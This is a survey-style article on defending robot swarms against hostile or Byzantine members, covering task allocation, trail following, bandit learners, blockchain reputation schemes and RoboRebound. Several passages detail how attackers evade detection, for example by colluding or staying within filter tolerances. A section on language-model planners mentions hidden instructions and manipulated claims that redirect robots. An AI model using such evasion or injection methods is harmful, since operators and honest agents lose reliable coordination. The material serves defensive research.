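Suppose twenty depot robots have a threshold of 10 for clearing the path, and s is the number of obstacles they believe are in the way (again, the numbers are invented). With five obstacles, P is 25/125, or 0.2, and four robots go on average. If a hostile robot convinces the others that there are twenty obstacles, P rises to 400/500, or 0.8, and an average of sixteen robots go, leaving four to carry crates. The attack involves no bids or claims to tasks, and the deceived robots all follow their rule correctly.

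Robots that only pretend to work have the opposite effect. If there are twenty obstacles but hostile robots falsely report removing fifteen, the number of honest robots that come to help falls from sixteen to four.

The success of this deception depends on how robots measure demand. If they rely on reports, it can continue indefinitely. If they can see the obstacles themselves, the work that the pretenders leave undone piles up, and the rising demand brings more honest robots. Suppose each robot decides afresh at every step and four working robots can keep up with new obstacles. With twenty honest robots, demand settles at 5. If five of the twenty only pretend to work, the other fifteen must each work with probability P = 4/15, which they reach when demand is only slightly higher, at about 6. But if the job needs sixteen robots, obstacles accumulate even when all fifteen honest robots work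 at every step.

Giving robots different thresholds reduces the number that a given false report diverts. If ten of the twenty have a threshold of 10 and the other ten have a threshold of 40, a false report of twenty obstacles draws ten robots instead of sixteen. If real demand grows to 60, about seventeen will eventually respond, so most of the reserve is still available for serious problems. But an attacker that can report any number could claim 60, so mixed thresholds help only if something else limits how large a false report can be.

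Filtering extreme reports, as W-MSR does when robots average values, would provide such a limit, but it is less suitable for task allocation because demand is often local and sudden. The first honest robot to find a landslide on the path would report much higher demand than its neighbours, and a filter would discard its report as an outlier.

### Switching tasks at random

Robots can avoid the problem of false demand by not responding to demand at all. In random switching, each robot moves from one task to another at a fixed rate, which the designer chooses so that the swarm settles into the right proportions. With two tasks, let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of robots at each, k₁₂ the rate of moving from task 1 to task 2, and k₂₁ the rate of moving back. Then

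dx₁/dt = k₂₁ · x₂ − k₁₂ · x₁,

and the share at task 1 settles at k₂₁/(k₁₂ + k₂₁). With rates of 0.1 and 0.3 a minute, for example, 75 per cent of the robots end up at task 1. *Optimized Stochastic Policies for Task Allocation in Swarms of Robots* chooses the rates by optimisation and tests them on 250 simulated robots that redistribute themselves among four buildings to survey the perimeters.

If the rates are fixed, hostile robots can't change what the honest ones do by sending messages. Suppose ten robots in a swarm of 100 sit at task 2 and do nothing. The other 90 still split 75% to 25%, so on average task 1 has 67.5 working robots and task 2 has 22.5. The swarm loses a tenth of its labour, which is the attackers' share of the swarm. Zealots in a vote do disproportionate damage because honest robots copy them. However, fixed rates also prevent the swarm from responding when the work really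 changes.

Feedback makes the swarm more adaptable but also easier to mislead. Suppose the robots count how many are at each task and adjust their rates to keep 25 at task 2. They count the 10 idle robots as workers, so honest robots leave until only 15 honest ones remain. The attackers have cut the labour at task 2 by 40 per cent instead of 10 per cent, without sending a message.

In 2017 Maushart and colleagues studied how to detect intruders in swarms that switch tasks at random. A simple calculation shows that counting the robots at each task could reveal intruders, but that it takes repeated counts. In a swarm of 100 divided equally among four tasks, each task should have 25 robots on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. If five of the 100 are intruders that stay at one task, the expected number there rises to 28.75. This increase is too small to distinguish from chance in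 a single count, but the average of twelve counts would be about three standard errors above 25. The counts must be far enough apart for the robots to switch tasks in between.

Counting can reveal that something is wrong, but it does not identify the intruders. An intruder that switches tasks at the right rates but does no work leaves the counts unchanged. To judge individuals, the robots have to meet and observe one another often enough, which is difficult when their neighbours keep changing. In *Adaptive Malicious Robot Detection in Dynamic Topologies*, Cavorsi, Jadhav and colleagues (2022) choose the rates of the robots' random movement so that every robot periodically observes every other one, while the swarm keeps the desired distribution over its sites.

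### Learned bids and language-model planners

Research from 2025 and 2026 has improved task allocation but has done little to test it against dishonest robots. *Auction-Consensus Algorithm with Learned Bidding Scheme for Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Tarawneh and colleagues, 2026) replaced CBBA's bidding formula with a neural network trained in simulation. All the robots were honest. In groups of five, the best-performing network produced routes with a median efficiency of about 90 per cent of the optimum, excluding runs in which the robots failed to agree.

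The robots ran out of time in 95 of 1,000 test cases with five robots, and in 7 of 1,000 with twenty. CBBA's usual guarantees may not apply, because nothing forces the learned bids to fall as a robot's bundle grows. Since auctions sometimes fail even when every robot is honest, an attacker that prevents agreement by changing its bids is harder to notice. A second network with a memory of earlier rounds never ran out of time, but its advantage over CBBA almost disappeared in groups of twenty.

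Learned bids may also be harder to check. When bids follow a formula, a robot that knows its neighbour's position and route can calculate what the neighbour should have bid. It would also need the neighbour's past observations if the bids came from a neural network with memory.

Work on language-model planners mostly considers attacks on the planner or its information. *Decentralized Intent-Based Multi-Robot Task Planner with LLM Oracles on Hyperledger Fabric* (2026) has four language models from different companies write plans for four robots with different skills, and assumes that one model is malicious. In one example, a hidden instruction disrupts the order of the tasks. The design requires fewer than a third of the models to be malicious, so with four models it can tolerate only one. Tolerating a malicious model protects the robots from a dishonest planner, but it doesn't address a robot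 that accepts its part of an honest plan and does nothing.

*Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) studies false claims about the surroundings, such as a report that robots can't use a certain area. Its planner reserves paths for the robots one after another, so rerouting one robot can change the paths available to those planned later, even if they were never going near the area. This resembles false demand, because a single report can redirect robots that have no direct knowledge of the place it describes. The proposed defence has robots verify, adapt or hold, to coordinate checking the claim with continuing the mission. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) has language models reach agreement when some of them are dishonest, but the models answer questions with checkable answers and have no physical work to divide.

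The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites earlier research that found multi-robot task allocation lacks both authentication and guarantees against Byzantine robots. Authentication is the easier of the two to add, but even with it, a hostile robot could still bid 9 on task 1 in its own name and leave the work undone.

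## Exploring or committing: false reports about what has been found

After the depot robots have divided up the known work, the swarm must still decide how many of them should keep looking for something better. Exploration means searching for new sites, crates or routes, and exploitation means using the ones the swarm already knows. Usually nobody sets the balance between them directly. Each robot stops searching when the reports it receives make a find look good enough, so false reports can shift the balance for the whole swarm.

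An attacker can make the swarm commit too early. Suppose twelve of the twenty robots are scouting, and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding the best site on each trip (the numbers are invented). Together they have a 46 per cent chance of finding it in one round of trips. If a hostile robot exaggerates the quality of a mediocre site and nine scouts stop searching to work there, the remaining three have a 14 per cent chance.

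The attacker can also keep the search going indefinitely. It can report that a good site has flooded, or keep announcing better sites further away, so that robots abandon what they have found and go to check. This attack is hard to notice because the swarm looks much like one that has not found anything yet.

### Why early lies are stronger

In 1990 Deneubourg and colleagues proposed a formula for how Argentine ants choose between two branches of a scent trail, and it applies equally well to robots that leave marks. If paths A and B carry A and B marks, the next ant takes path A with probability

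P(A) = (20 + A)² / [(20 + A)² + (20 + B)²].

In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* (2012), Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues explain the two constants. The 20 acts as a threshold, so a few marks hardly affect the choice. The exponent, 2, makes ants choose the stronger trail more often than its share of the marks would suggest. The colony can settle on a single branch only if the exponent is greater than 1.

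With ten marks on each path, the chance of choosing A is one half. If a hostile robot adds 40 false marks to B, the chance of choosing A drops to 30²/(30² + 70²) = 900/5,800, or about 0.16. If each honest robot then leaves one mark on the path it takes, the chance falls further, to about 0.06 after another 100 robots. On average, A would gain only about 22 marks after the attack, however many robots followed. With an exponent of 1, the false marks would lower the chance to 0.3, where it would stay on average.

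The same false marks do much less damage if they are added later. If A already has 200 honest marks and B has ten, the 40 false marks reduce the chance of choosing A only from 0.98 to 0.91, and A's lead keeps growing. The same feedback helps zealots that start promoting a site before honest robots have found a better one.

Making robots respond in simple proportion to the marks might not prevent this. Perna and colleagues filmed ants exploring an empty arena, estimated the scent at each point from earlier traffic, and found that individual ants respond proportionally. An ant's turn depends on the difference between the scent on its left and right, divided by the total. Simulated ants that followed this rule still formed trails. Perna and colleagues showed mathematically that random variation in the ants' direction can turn a proportional response into the disproportionate choice in the 1990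 formula.

### Evaporation forgets lies and truths

Scent evaporates, and designers of robot swarms often make artificial marks fade too. If nobody added marks after the attack in the example, the chance of choosing A would recover from 0.16 to about 0.40 once the marks had halved three times. Marks left by honest robots fade just as fast, so the swarm would lose true reports too.

In practice the robots keep adding marks, so a false trail can outlast the marks that started it. Suppose the robots lay ten marks a minute in total, and marks evaporate at 10 per cent a minute. Half an hour after the attack, only about two of the 40 false marks are left, but more than 90 per cent of the robots are taking path B because they are following marks left by honest robots.

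Faster evaporation can prevent this. When the paths are equally good, each trail is steady if it gains marks as fast as it loses them. Under the formula, this happens only when A = B or A × B = 400. Unequal trails can meet the second condition only if the two paths together hold more than 40 marks. At an evaporation rate of 10 per cent a minute, they hold about 100, and one path ends up with 96 per cent of the traffic. At 50 per cent a minute, they hold about 20, so the robots always drift back to an even split. They therefore recover from any false report but never commit to either path.

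Even without an attacker, real ants can get stuck on a longer trail. In 1989 Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants a long path to food and opened a shorter one after the ants had established a trail. In most trials, the majority kept using the long path.

### Starving a simulated ant colony

In *Hacking the Colony*, Aswale, López and colleagues (2022) tested false trails on 1,024 simulated ants with one nest and one food source. Honest ants laid "home" scent on the way out and "food" scent on the way back. When searching, an ant sampled 32 random points nearby and headed for the one with the most food scent. The hostile ants, or "detractors", constantly laid food scent that no ant could distinguish from the genuine scent.

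The detractors started in the nest, facing the food, and began laying scent after 100 of the 50,000 time steps. At first their marks weakened with time, and the trap failed after about 10,000 steps. Aswale and colleagues then let each detractor return to full strength whenever it passed through the nest. Strong false scent soon surrounded the nest, and honest ants circled in it without getting out. Honest food trails were at a disadvantage there because ants laid their strongest marks next to the food and weaker ones as they approached home.

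The proposed defence adds a third scent, a warning that honest ants lay while they look for food. Each ant has limited patience, which runs down as it follows food scent without finding food. The less patience it has, the stronger the warning it leaves. Ants ignore any food scent that is weaker than the warning on top of it. The table gives the average food per honest ant, with the defence at its best tested settings in the first two attacks.

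| Detractors in the colony | Evaporation of false scent | Food without the defence | Food with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.74 | – |
| 3.13% (32 ants) | Normal | 0.14 | More than 8 |
| 12.5% | Five times faster | 0.12 | Almost 8 |
| 50% | Never | 0.02 | 0.35 |

In the first attack, only 13 per cent of the honest ants ever delivered food, nearly all of them in the first fifth of the run. These ants found food before the trap closed, but once they returned home they could not get out again. If the false scent never evaporated, four detractors were enough to cut the amount of food delivered to 5 per cent of normal.

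The defence therefore recovered more than a third of the normal harvest in the first attack, but it depended on well-chosen settings. With too much or too little patience, or patience that recovered too slowly, the ants also distrusted good trails and brought back between one and five pieces of food each. The defence was at a disadvantage in the last attack because the false scent was permanent while the warnings evaporated.

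Aswale and colleagues did not let the detractors lay warnings. If detractors could, they might cover the true trail with warnings, and honest ants would ignore the trail and keep searching. The defence against early commitment would then let the attacker keep the swarm searching endlessly. A designer could reduce the risk by making warnings hard to forge, but a captured robot would still be able to produce them.

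### Directions that lead robots astray

False trails can also remove robots from a swarm. Luna and Lu (2025), in *Robust Mitigation Strategy for Misleading Pheromone Trails in Foraging Robot Swarms*, simulated 24 foraging robots that shared virtual trail markers in an arena ten metres square. Detractors posted markers next to capture sites, and any robot that went there was removed from the mission. Without detractors, the swarm collected about 85 per cent of the resources. Most of the decline came with the first detractors: the swarm collected 57.92 per cent with detractors set at 10 per cent, and 43.66 per cent with them at 50 per cent.

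The defence compares how long a robot takes to return with how long the trail should take. If the robot is late, every robot that posted markers in the same group of linked trails receives a strike, and five strikes lead to temporary isolation. Luna and Lu report that this improved collection by 16.06 per cent with the fewest detractors and 12.33 per cent with the most, so the swarm still did much worse than it would have without an attack. One reason may be that captured robots never return, so the swarm can lose five of its 24 robots before five strikes accumulate.

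Captures peaked at around the fourth minute and almost stopped by the sixteenth. Luna and Lu attribute this fall to the defence, but part of it may have occurred because captured robots cannot be caught again. In an earlier test without the defence, the detractors captured up to 92.5 per cent of the foragers. When robots in that test posted markers at the lowest frequency tested, the capture rate was only 14.31 per cent and the swarm collected the most, 73.19 per cent. But honest robots and detractors both posted less often, so the result does not show that a swarm can protect itself by reducing only its own markers.

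Robots that exchange directions by radio have the same weakness. In *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots*, Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues (2022) simulated 25 robots carrying items from a food site to a nest without satellite positioning. Each robot estimated the direction and distance to both sites from its own movements, and these estimates got worse as it travelled. When it met a robot that had visited a site more recently, it averaged that robot's estimate with its own. Honest robots made about 20 round trips each in 15,000 time steps.

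One saboteur halved the honest robots' harvest by sharing directions rotated by 90 degrees. It used the correct directions itself, so it kept visiting both sites and always had recent information to falsify. It also collected more than the robots it misled.

Van Calck and colleagues then made the robots sceptical, so that each used new directions only if they resembled its own or if two different robots had given it similar ones. With one saboteur present, sceptical robots collected nearly twice as much as trusting ones. Without a saboteur, they collected less than trusting robots, because sceptical robots with poor estimates sometimes got lost while waiting for confirmation. Two hostile robots can also get past the rule by giving similar false directions. In a thesis on foraging robots, Cerri found that this kind of protection fails when colluding robots share the same false information.

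In another proposal by Van Calck and colleagues, robots pay for directions only after delivering an item. The robot that carried the item keeps half the reward, and the robots that sold it directions share the rest. Sellers whose directions differed greatly from the others' get less. In the simulations, honest sellers became richer over time than saboteurs. The penalty for unusual directions assumes that most sellers are honest.

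### Learners that share recommendations

A robot that can try an option itself can also use the result to check a report about that option. Theorists study this with the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown average rewards. Each choice gives a reward that varies by chance, so the learner has to divide its trials between learning about the options and using the one that looks best. The work below is theoretical, and experiments have not shown that it holds for robot swarms.

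Regret measures how much reward a learner loses by not choosing the best option every time. If μ₁ is the average reward of the best option and μ(t) that of the option chosen on trial t, the regret after T trials is

R = Σ [μ₁ − μ(t)], summed from t = 1 to t = T,

averaged over chance. For example, if three sites yield 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on average, a robot that makes 20 of its 100 trips to the second and ten to the third has a regret of 20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.4 = 6.

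Let Δ be the difference in average reward between the best option and each of the others. Ignoring constant factors, a good learner needs about log(T)/Δ² trials to rule out one bad option, and each trial adds Δ to its regret. Its total regret is therefore about K·log(T)/Δ. A group of n learners can do better if each permanently tests its own K/n options and occasionally asks another learner for its favourite. Once the best option has spread through the group, each learner's regret grows only as (K/n)·log(T)/Δ.

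A malicious adviser wastes trials by recommending bad options, which the honest learners must then test. If a bad option's average reward is Δ = 0.1 below the best option's, and each learner has T = 10,000 trials, ruling it out takes roughly 900 of them. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) proves that one malicious adviser recommending options at random can cancel the long-run advantage of cooperation, however many honest learners there are, because every learner eventually tests every option.

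### Blocking bad advisers

Vial and colleagues propose that learners temporarily block advisers whose recommendations turn out badly. The trials come in phases of increasing length. If the option an adviser recommends is not the learner's most-used option in the next phase, the learner blocks that adviser for a period that depends on the phase number. For example, if the block lasts until the square of the phase number, bad advice in phase 10 blocks the adviser until phase 100, and bad advice soon after that blocks it until about phase 10,000.

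Early blocks need to be short because honest learners also give bad advice before they have enough data. One of them may be the only learner testing the best option, and a permanent block could stop the others from learning about that option. Later, honest learners rarely give bad advice, so blocks can be long, which leaves a malicious adviser few chances to waste the honest learners' trials.

With m malicious advisers, each honest learner's regret grows as (m + K/n)·log(T)/Δ. Cooperation therefore beats learning alone when m + K/n is less than K, or

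m < K(1 − 1/n).

With 100 options and 25 honest learners, the limit is 96 malicious advisers, but this is too optimistic for practical use because it leaves out constant factors. If blocks last until the square of the phase number and the other options are equally bad, the full theorem guarantees that regret grows more slowly than in learning alone only when there are at most 29 malicious advisers. The theorem also adds extra regret at the start, which could outweigh the benefit in a short mission.

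Even 29 is more than the number of honest learners. The voting rules described earlier fail long before hostile robots become a majority, but a learner here tries an option and judges it by the reward, not by how many advisers favour it. The proof allows the malicious advisers any strategy, including collusion, so it also covers advisers that lie about other things or give good advice at first to gain trust.

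Vial and colleagues also ran 50 simulations with 25 honest learners, ten malicious ones and 100 options. Blocking reduced regret to less than half of what it was without blocking. This held even when the attackers could see which bad option each learner had tested least and recommended that one.

For a robot, though, each trial may require a journey. A depot robot that had to make 900 trips to reject one site would run out of battery long before it benefited from cooperation. The theory also assumes that each option's average reward stays the same, but a site can flood or dry out.

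### When honest learners block each other

The 2020 proof assumes that every learner can consult every other one, which robots with short-range radios cannot do. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, found that their own blocking rule can fail badly without this assumption. In their example, honest learners form a line, all of them are in contact with one malicious adviser, and only the learner at one end starts with the best option. News of that option has to pass along the line, but the adviser can time its recommendations so that honest neighbours keep blocking each other.

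The delay before the last learner hears of the best option grows as exp(exp(n/3)), where n is the number of honest learners. For a line of twelve honest learners, the delay is about 5 × 10²³ trials, ignoring constants. Without blocking, it would grow only in proportion to n.

Their remedy adds a second condition, so that a learner blocks an adviser only if the recommended option does badly and the learner's own favourite has not changed recently. A learner whose favourite is still changing has no good basis for judging others. Under this rule the best option spreads reasonably fast through any connected network, and each learner's long-run regret depends only on the malicious advisers in direct contact with it. In simulations on random networks, the original rule did worse than not blocking at all when half the possible links existed, and worse than learning alone when a quarter did. The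 refined rule did better than not blocking at every density tested.

In *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025), learners share their measured rewards instead of naming a preferred option. For each option, a learner filters out extreme averages, much as robots do under W-MSR. It never rules out an option completely, so it can recover from false data that gets past the filter. The learners exchange data only at the end of increasingly long periods, which keeps the number of messages low.

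This method needs an upper limit α, below one half, on the share of any learner's neighbours that are Byzantine. Each learner still benefits from having more neighbours, but the benefit is reduced by a factor of 1/(1 − 2α). This factor is 2 when a quarter of the neighbours may be Byzantine and 5 when two fifths may be. An earlier method for the same setting guaranteed only a fixed improvement over learning alone, however many neighbours a learner had.

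However, Hu and colleagues' bound on regret grows with the square of log(T). With ten learners in each neighbourhood, α = 0.25 and 10,000 trials, the extra factor of log(T) is about 9, while cooperation divides the regret by 5. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a group this small does better than ten learners working alone, although it may do so in practice. A swarm spread out to explore will often have neighbourhoods this small.

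## Identifying and expelling hostile robots

A learner that blocks a bad adviser protects only itself, and every other learner has to identify that adviser separately. A swarm can avoid this duplication by pooling its evidence and deciding jointly which members to stop trusting. Most methods for doing so assume that every robot receives its identity before the mission and that no robots join later.

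### False accusations and missed detections

A swarm that judges its members can treat an honest robot as hostile (a false accusation) or keep trusting a hostile one (a missed detection). A stricter test reduces missed detections but increases false accusations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a depot site is dry and honest reports scatter around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the swarm rejects reports more than 0.20 away from 0.50, it rejects about 4.6 per cent of honest reports. Expelling a robot after one rejection would remove about 61 per cent of the honest robots by the time each had sent twenty reports. A tolerance of 0.30 would reduce that to about 5 per cent, but a lying robot could then report up to 0.80 without being rejected, instead of up to 0.70.

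A careful liar might always report 0.69. One such report proves little, because about one honest report in 35 is at least as high. An average of 0.69 over twenty reports is much stronger evidence, since it is more than eight standard errors above 0.50. But it shows only that the robot is consistently wrong. A robot with a dirty or badly calibrated sensor can repeat the same error just as consistently, and *Swarm Oracle* concludes that it is often impossible to tell faults from malice. The calculation also assumes that the swarm knows the true value, but in practice the swarm must estimate it from the same reports.

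Hostile robots can cause false accusations too, for example by standing in front of an honest robot's camera until its reports look wrong.

### Checking votes against a shared record

One way to identify hostile robots is to check whether they follow the voting procedure instead of whether their readings are true. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018) did this in simulation in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*. They used a blockchain because the swarm needed a record of past votes that no single robot could rewrite.

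Each robot keeps a copy of the record, which consists of batches of signed entries called blocks. Every block contains a hash, a short code computed from the block before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to later blocks. The record also contains the smart contract, which every robot runs on the same entries in the same order, so they get the same result. Robots that lose contact can end up with different versions of the record, and when they meet again they keep the longest one. In this design, a robot had to solve a time-consuming puzzle to add a block, so an attacker could rewrite the record only with more than half of the swarm's computing power.

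Twenty robots had to decide whether black or white tiles were more common on a floor that was 66 per cent white. Half started with the opinion that black was more common and half with the opinion that white was. Each robot surveyed the floor and voted for its current colour, casting more votes if it had seen more of that colour. It then requested its next opinion from the contract, which drew two recorded votes at random, applied the voter rule or the majority rule, and recorded the result. If the robot later voted for a colour that didn't match this result, the contract blacklisted it and ignored its votes for the rest of the run.

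An honest robot always votes for the opinion the contract has given it, so this test produces no false accusations. A robot that had been out of contact for too long lost its current votes but was not blacklisted.

The Byzantine robots always voted black. If half the recorded votes are white, the voter rule assigns such a robot the white opinion about half the time, and its next black vote exposes it. Strobel and colleagues ran the test 50 times for each number of Byzantine robots from zero to nine. With the shared record, the chance of a correct decision stayed above one half for almost every number tested, whereas without it a few Byzantine robots pushed the chance below one half. However, they stopped each run when all the honest robots first agreed, which an operator who did not know which robots were honest could not do.

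The blacklist failed under a third rule, in which a robot changes its opinion only when it hears of a higher-quality option. The Byzantine robots claimed the maximum quality of 1, so the contract never required them to change and they never contradicted its record. A robot with a slightly better strategy could probably evade the test under the other two rules as well, by accepting every opinion it received but casting as many votes as possible for black and very few for white, though Strobel and colleagues did not try this.

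### Making robots pay to report

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) replaced the blacklist with a charge for reporting. The robots had to estimate the share of white tiles on a floor, and paid a deposit of 40 tokens for each estimate they sent. The contract collected estimates in batches, each with as many estimates as there were robots. It filtered them as in the 2020 experiments, accepting the whole first batch and later only estimates within 0.2 of the shared estimate.

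Robots whose estimates were accepted got their deposits back and split the deposits of the others equally. For example, if the contract rejects three of sixteen estimates, the other thirteen robots split 120 tokens, and each earns about 9.2.

Every robot also received a "universal basic income" of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This let robots start reporting and resume after a mistake, but the payments soon became rare. At one block every 15 seconds, a robot receives twelve payments in ten hours, enough for six reports. The contract does not filter the first batch, so it refunds each robot enough for one more report. A robot that always reports 0 can therefore send about seven reports in ten hours if the contract rejects all the later ones. The Byzantine robots in the long simulations each sent about seven reports, five of which came in the first hour.

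Strobel and colleagues tested the method on up to 24 Pi-pucks, small wheeled robots that each carry a cheap Linux computer. The floor was 25 per cent white, and the robots exchanged data only within 10 centimetres. With no Byzantine robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. With nine of the 24 robots (37.5 per cent) always reporting 0, the median error stayed below 2.2 points, whereas a plain average would be about 9.4 points too low. Each condition had only five runs with real robots, but twenty simulated runs gave similar results. In simulation, robots that reported random values did no more damage than those that always reported 0. Agreement took longer as the number of Byzantine robots grew, because the contract had fewer usable estimates.

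The published rules do not fully explain this accuracy. With nine zeros among 24 reports, the first shared estimate should be about 0.16. A report of 0 is then within the tolerance, so the contract should refund it and keep including it in the average. The contract would start rejecting zeros only after a batch that happened to contain four or fewer. The measured errors show that the swarm did recover, but on a floor with so few white tiles, a false report of 0 differs little from an acceptable one.

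The method also wrongly penalized some honest robots. In one ten-hour simulation with 24 robots, two of the eighteen honest robots earned far fewer tokens than the other honest ones because they had sent poor estimates early on, after only a few sensor readings. The basic income kept them from being shut out, but they had less influence on the result.

Missed detections are harder to prevent, since a robot whose false reports stay within the tolerance keeps its tokens. Strobel and colleagues suggest that robots could first send a hash of their estimates and reveal the estimates only when enough hashes have arrived, so that no robot could adjust a false estimate to fit the others' reports. They also argue that a robot that behaved well until it had saved up tokens would gain little, because the contract would still reject any report outside the tolerance.

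### A blocklist built from accusations

Deposits work when the contract can compare every report with one shared estimate. For other tasks, Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, proposed a method in which robots accuse one another based on what they observe. In their main example, a swarm follows a moving target. If a robot passes a place where the target should be according to another robot's report, and doesn't see it, it signs an accusation against that robot. The honest robots pass the accusation on until they all have it.

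Wardega and colleagues assume that honest robots accuse only Byzantine ones. An accusation therefore proves that at least one of the two robots is Byzantine, but not which one, because Byzantine robots can accuse anyone. Each robot looks for the largest set of accuser-accused pairs in which no robot appears twice, and ignores observations from both members of every pair. Each pair contains at least one Byzantine robot, so F Byzantine robots can cause at most F honest ones to be ignored.

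In an example with seven robots, robots 1 and 6 report false sightings. Robot 0 accuses robot 1, robot 5 accuses robot 6, and robot 3 accuses both. The swarm pairs 3 with 6 and 0 with 1, and blocks all four. It still trusts robots 2, 4 and 5. The two honest robots it blocked, 0 and 3, continue to follow the target and relay messages.

If robot 3 had been the only accuser, the swarm could have formed only one pair, and one liar would have been left unblocked. The swarm can be sure of blocking all the Byzantine robots only if every group of k of them has at least k different honest accusers.

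Wardega and colleagues claim several advantages over W-MSR, the filter that discards extreme values. Their protocol does not require knowing F in advance, and it works for tasks without averaging. One honest robot can spread a new sighting, while W-MSR needs F + 1. The protocol also needs a connectivity of only F + 1, compared with the 2F + 1 they give for W-MSR. This may understate the difference, because LeBlanc and colleagues showed that robots can deadlock under W-MSR even with a connectivity of 2F + 1.

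In a simulation with 200 honest robots and 100 Byzantine ones, the honest robots had blocked all the attackers by about time step 400 and then followed the target with almost no error. With W-MSR and F = 100, information about the target's movements could not spread. With F = 15, part of the swarm followed the target, but the attackers never lost their influence. Under the pairing rule, blocking the 100 attackers also meant ignoring observations from 100 of the 200 honest robots.

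The attackers can do a lot of damage before the swarm blocks them. In a second task, 100 honest robots had to synchronise their clocks while 45 Byzantine robots reported a time 1,000 steps ahead. The honest clocks repeatedly jumped by the full 1,000 steps until around step 400. In a third task, 40 honest robots had to work out their positions with help from 80 others that knew their own. False positions from 50 Byzantine robots caused early errors of nearly 20 metres.

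The assumption about honest accusers is the weakest part of the method. A robot whose camera fails to detect a real target may accuse an honest robot, and the swarm could block both, though neither is Byzantine. The limit of one honest robot lost per Byzantine robot would then no longer hold. These mistakes would also accumulate over a long mission, since the method has no procedure for removing a robot from the blocklist. Wardega and colleagues list unreliable accusations as future work.

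### Reducing a robot's vote instead of expelling it

*Swarm Oracle* describes a system that never expels robots, because fault detection can produce false accusations and a faulty robot may recover. Each robot's vote is weighted by the number of reputation tokens it holds, and a robot that keeps voting with the minority gradually loses influence.

Twelve Pi-pucks moved among red, green and blue landmarks. Only the red one carried a tag marking it as valuable. A robot that reached a landmark reported its colour, voted on whether it was valuable, and deposited a fixed fraction of its tokens. The contract grouped similar colours into proposals and settled each proposal by majority once robots holding two thirds of all tokens had voted on it.

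This quorum explains why the system tolerates only attackers who hold up to one third of the tokens. If a decision needs a share q of the tokens, attackers with more than 1 − q can block it by staying silent. Attackers with more than q/2 can form a majority among the first voters to reach the quorum, and so force a false decision. The two limits are equal at q = 2/3, where both are one third.

| Quorum | Attackers can block a decision with more than | Attackers can force a false decision with more than |
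|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% |

The system became slower well before it reached this limit. In 200 trials with real robots, one or two attackers lengthened the time to agreement by less than 50 per cent, but three or four lengthened it sharply. When attackers lied, the honest robots had to spend time voting down false proposals. When attackers stayed silent, the number of reports did not change, but the swarm had to wait for nearly all of the other robots, and for all eight of them when four of the twelve were silent. Attackers that lied about the green and blue landmarks and ignored the red one increased the time and number of reports the most overall. Attackers that physically blocked the others delayed agreement by about as much, and three or four of them could form a wall in front of the red landmark.

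After each decision, the majority shares the minority's deposits and some newly issued tokens. Suppose each of twelve robots starts with 100 tokens and deposits a third of them, and the contract issues 400 new ones, the proportions used in most of the experiments. If eight honest robots outvote four attackers, the attackers' share of all tokens falls from 33.3 to 16.7 per cent. If the attackers do not vote, it falls to 25 per cent, because all the new tokens go to robots that voted.

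A wrong decision has the opposite effect. If the four attackers and one faulty robot outvote three honest robots before the rest have voted, the attackers' share rises to 50 per cent. This may help to explain why the attackers ended up with more than 60 per cent of the tokens in five of 400 longer simulations with four attackers. In the other 395, the average time to agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 after about five agreements, and the number of reports needed fell from 22 to 13. The experimenters left the five failures out of these averages because the system was then operating beyond its design limit, so the averages describe only the runs in which it recovered.

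### Shutting down a robot that can do physical harm

Ignoring a robot's messages does not stop it from ramming the others or blocking their way. In computer networks, designers often deal with Byzantine machines by running the same program on several computers and outvoting any that disagree. Gandhi and colleagues explain that this does not suit robots. An attacker who captures a robot also captures any copies of the program on board, and the links between moving robots are too unreliable for copies on other robots to steer it quickly enough.

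RoboRebound offers a weaker guarantee called bounded-time interaction. A compromised robot may misbehave briefly, but its own hardware shuts it down within a fixed time. Each robot carries two small trusted chips, one between the sensors and the main computer and the other between the computer and the motors and radio. Both keep a running hash of everything that passes through them.

The main computer stores the full log and regularly sends the latest part to its neighbours. Each neighbour runs the same control program on the logged sensor readings and messages, and checks that the program produces the logged movements and transmissions. If they match, the neighbour sends back a pass that soon expires. A robot needs current passes from F + 1 others, at least one of which must be honest if no more than F robots are compromised. Without them, the second chip puts the robot into a safe mode,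 for example by disconnecting its motors.

A robot that veers left can therefore no longer justify the turn by falsely reporting a wind from the right, because the first chip has recorded what the sensor measured. But the chip cannot detect when someone has interfered with what the sensor measures, for instance by covering a camera.

Gandhi and colleagues simulated a flock of 25 robots in which one was compromised after 15 seconds and began sending false positions while posing as the others. Without RoboRebound, the attacker was still keeping the honest robots away from their destination when the run ended at 150 seconds. With RoboRebound, the attacker disturbed the flock only briefly before losing its passes, and the flock finished in roughly the same place as one with no attacker.

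The two chips cost about €3 each and run 106 and 145 lines of code, few enough for a person to check carefully. In the worst case calculated, the work used 17 per cent of one chip's capacity and 6 per cent of the other's. Auditing used more radio capacity than the flocking messages did, but stayed well within the channel's limit. In simulations with up to 324 robots at a constant spacing, the overhead per robot levelled off as the flock grew, because each robot dealt only with its neighbours. The team tested the chips on a real wheeled robot but studied whole flocks only in simulation.

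RoboRebound puts the burden of proof on each robot, which has to keep showing that it is behaving correctly. Hostile robots could exploit this to make a kind of false accusation, by surrounding an honest robot and refusing to issue passes until its hardware shut it down. Gandhi and colleagues reply that radio usually reaches beyond the nearest robots, and no honest robot was shut down in their simulations. But in a swarm as sparse as the tile-counting ones, a robot might often have too few neighbours in range even without an attack.

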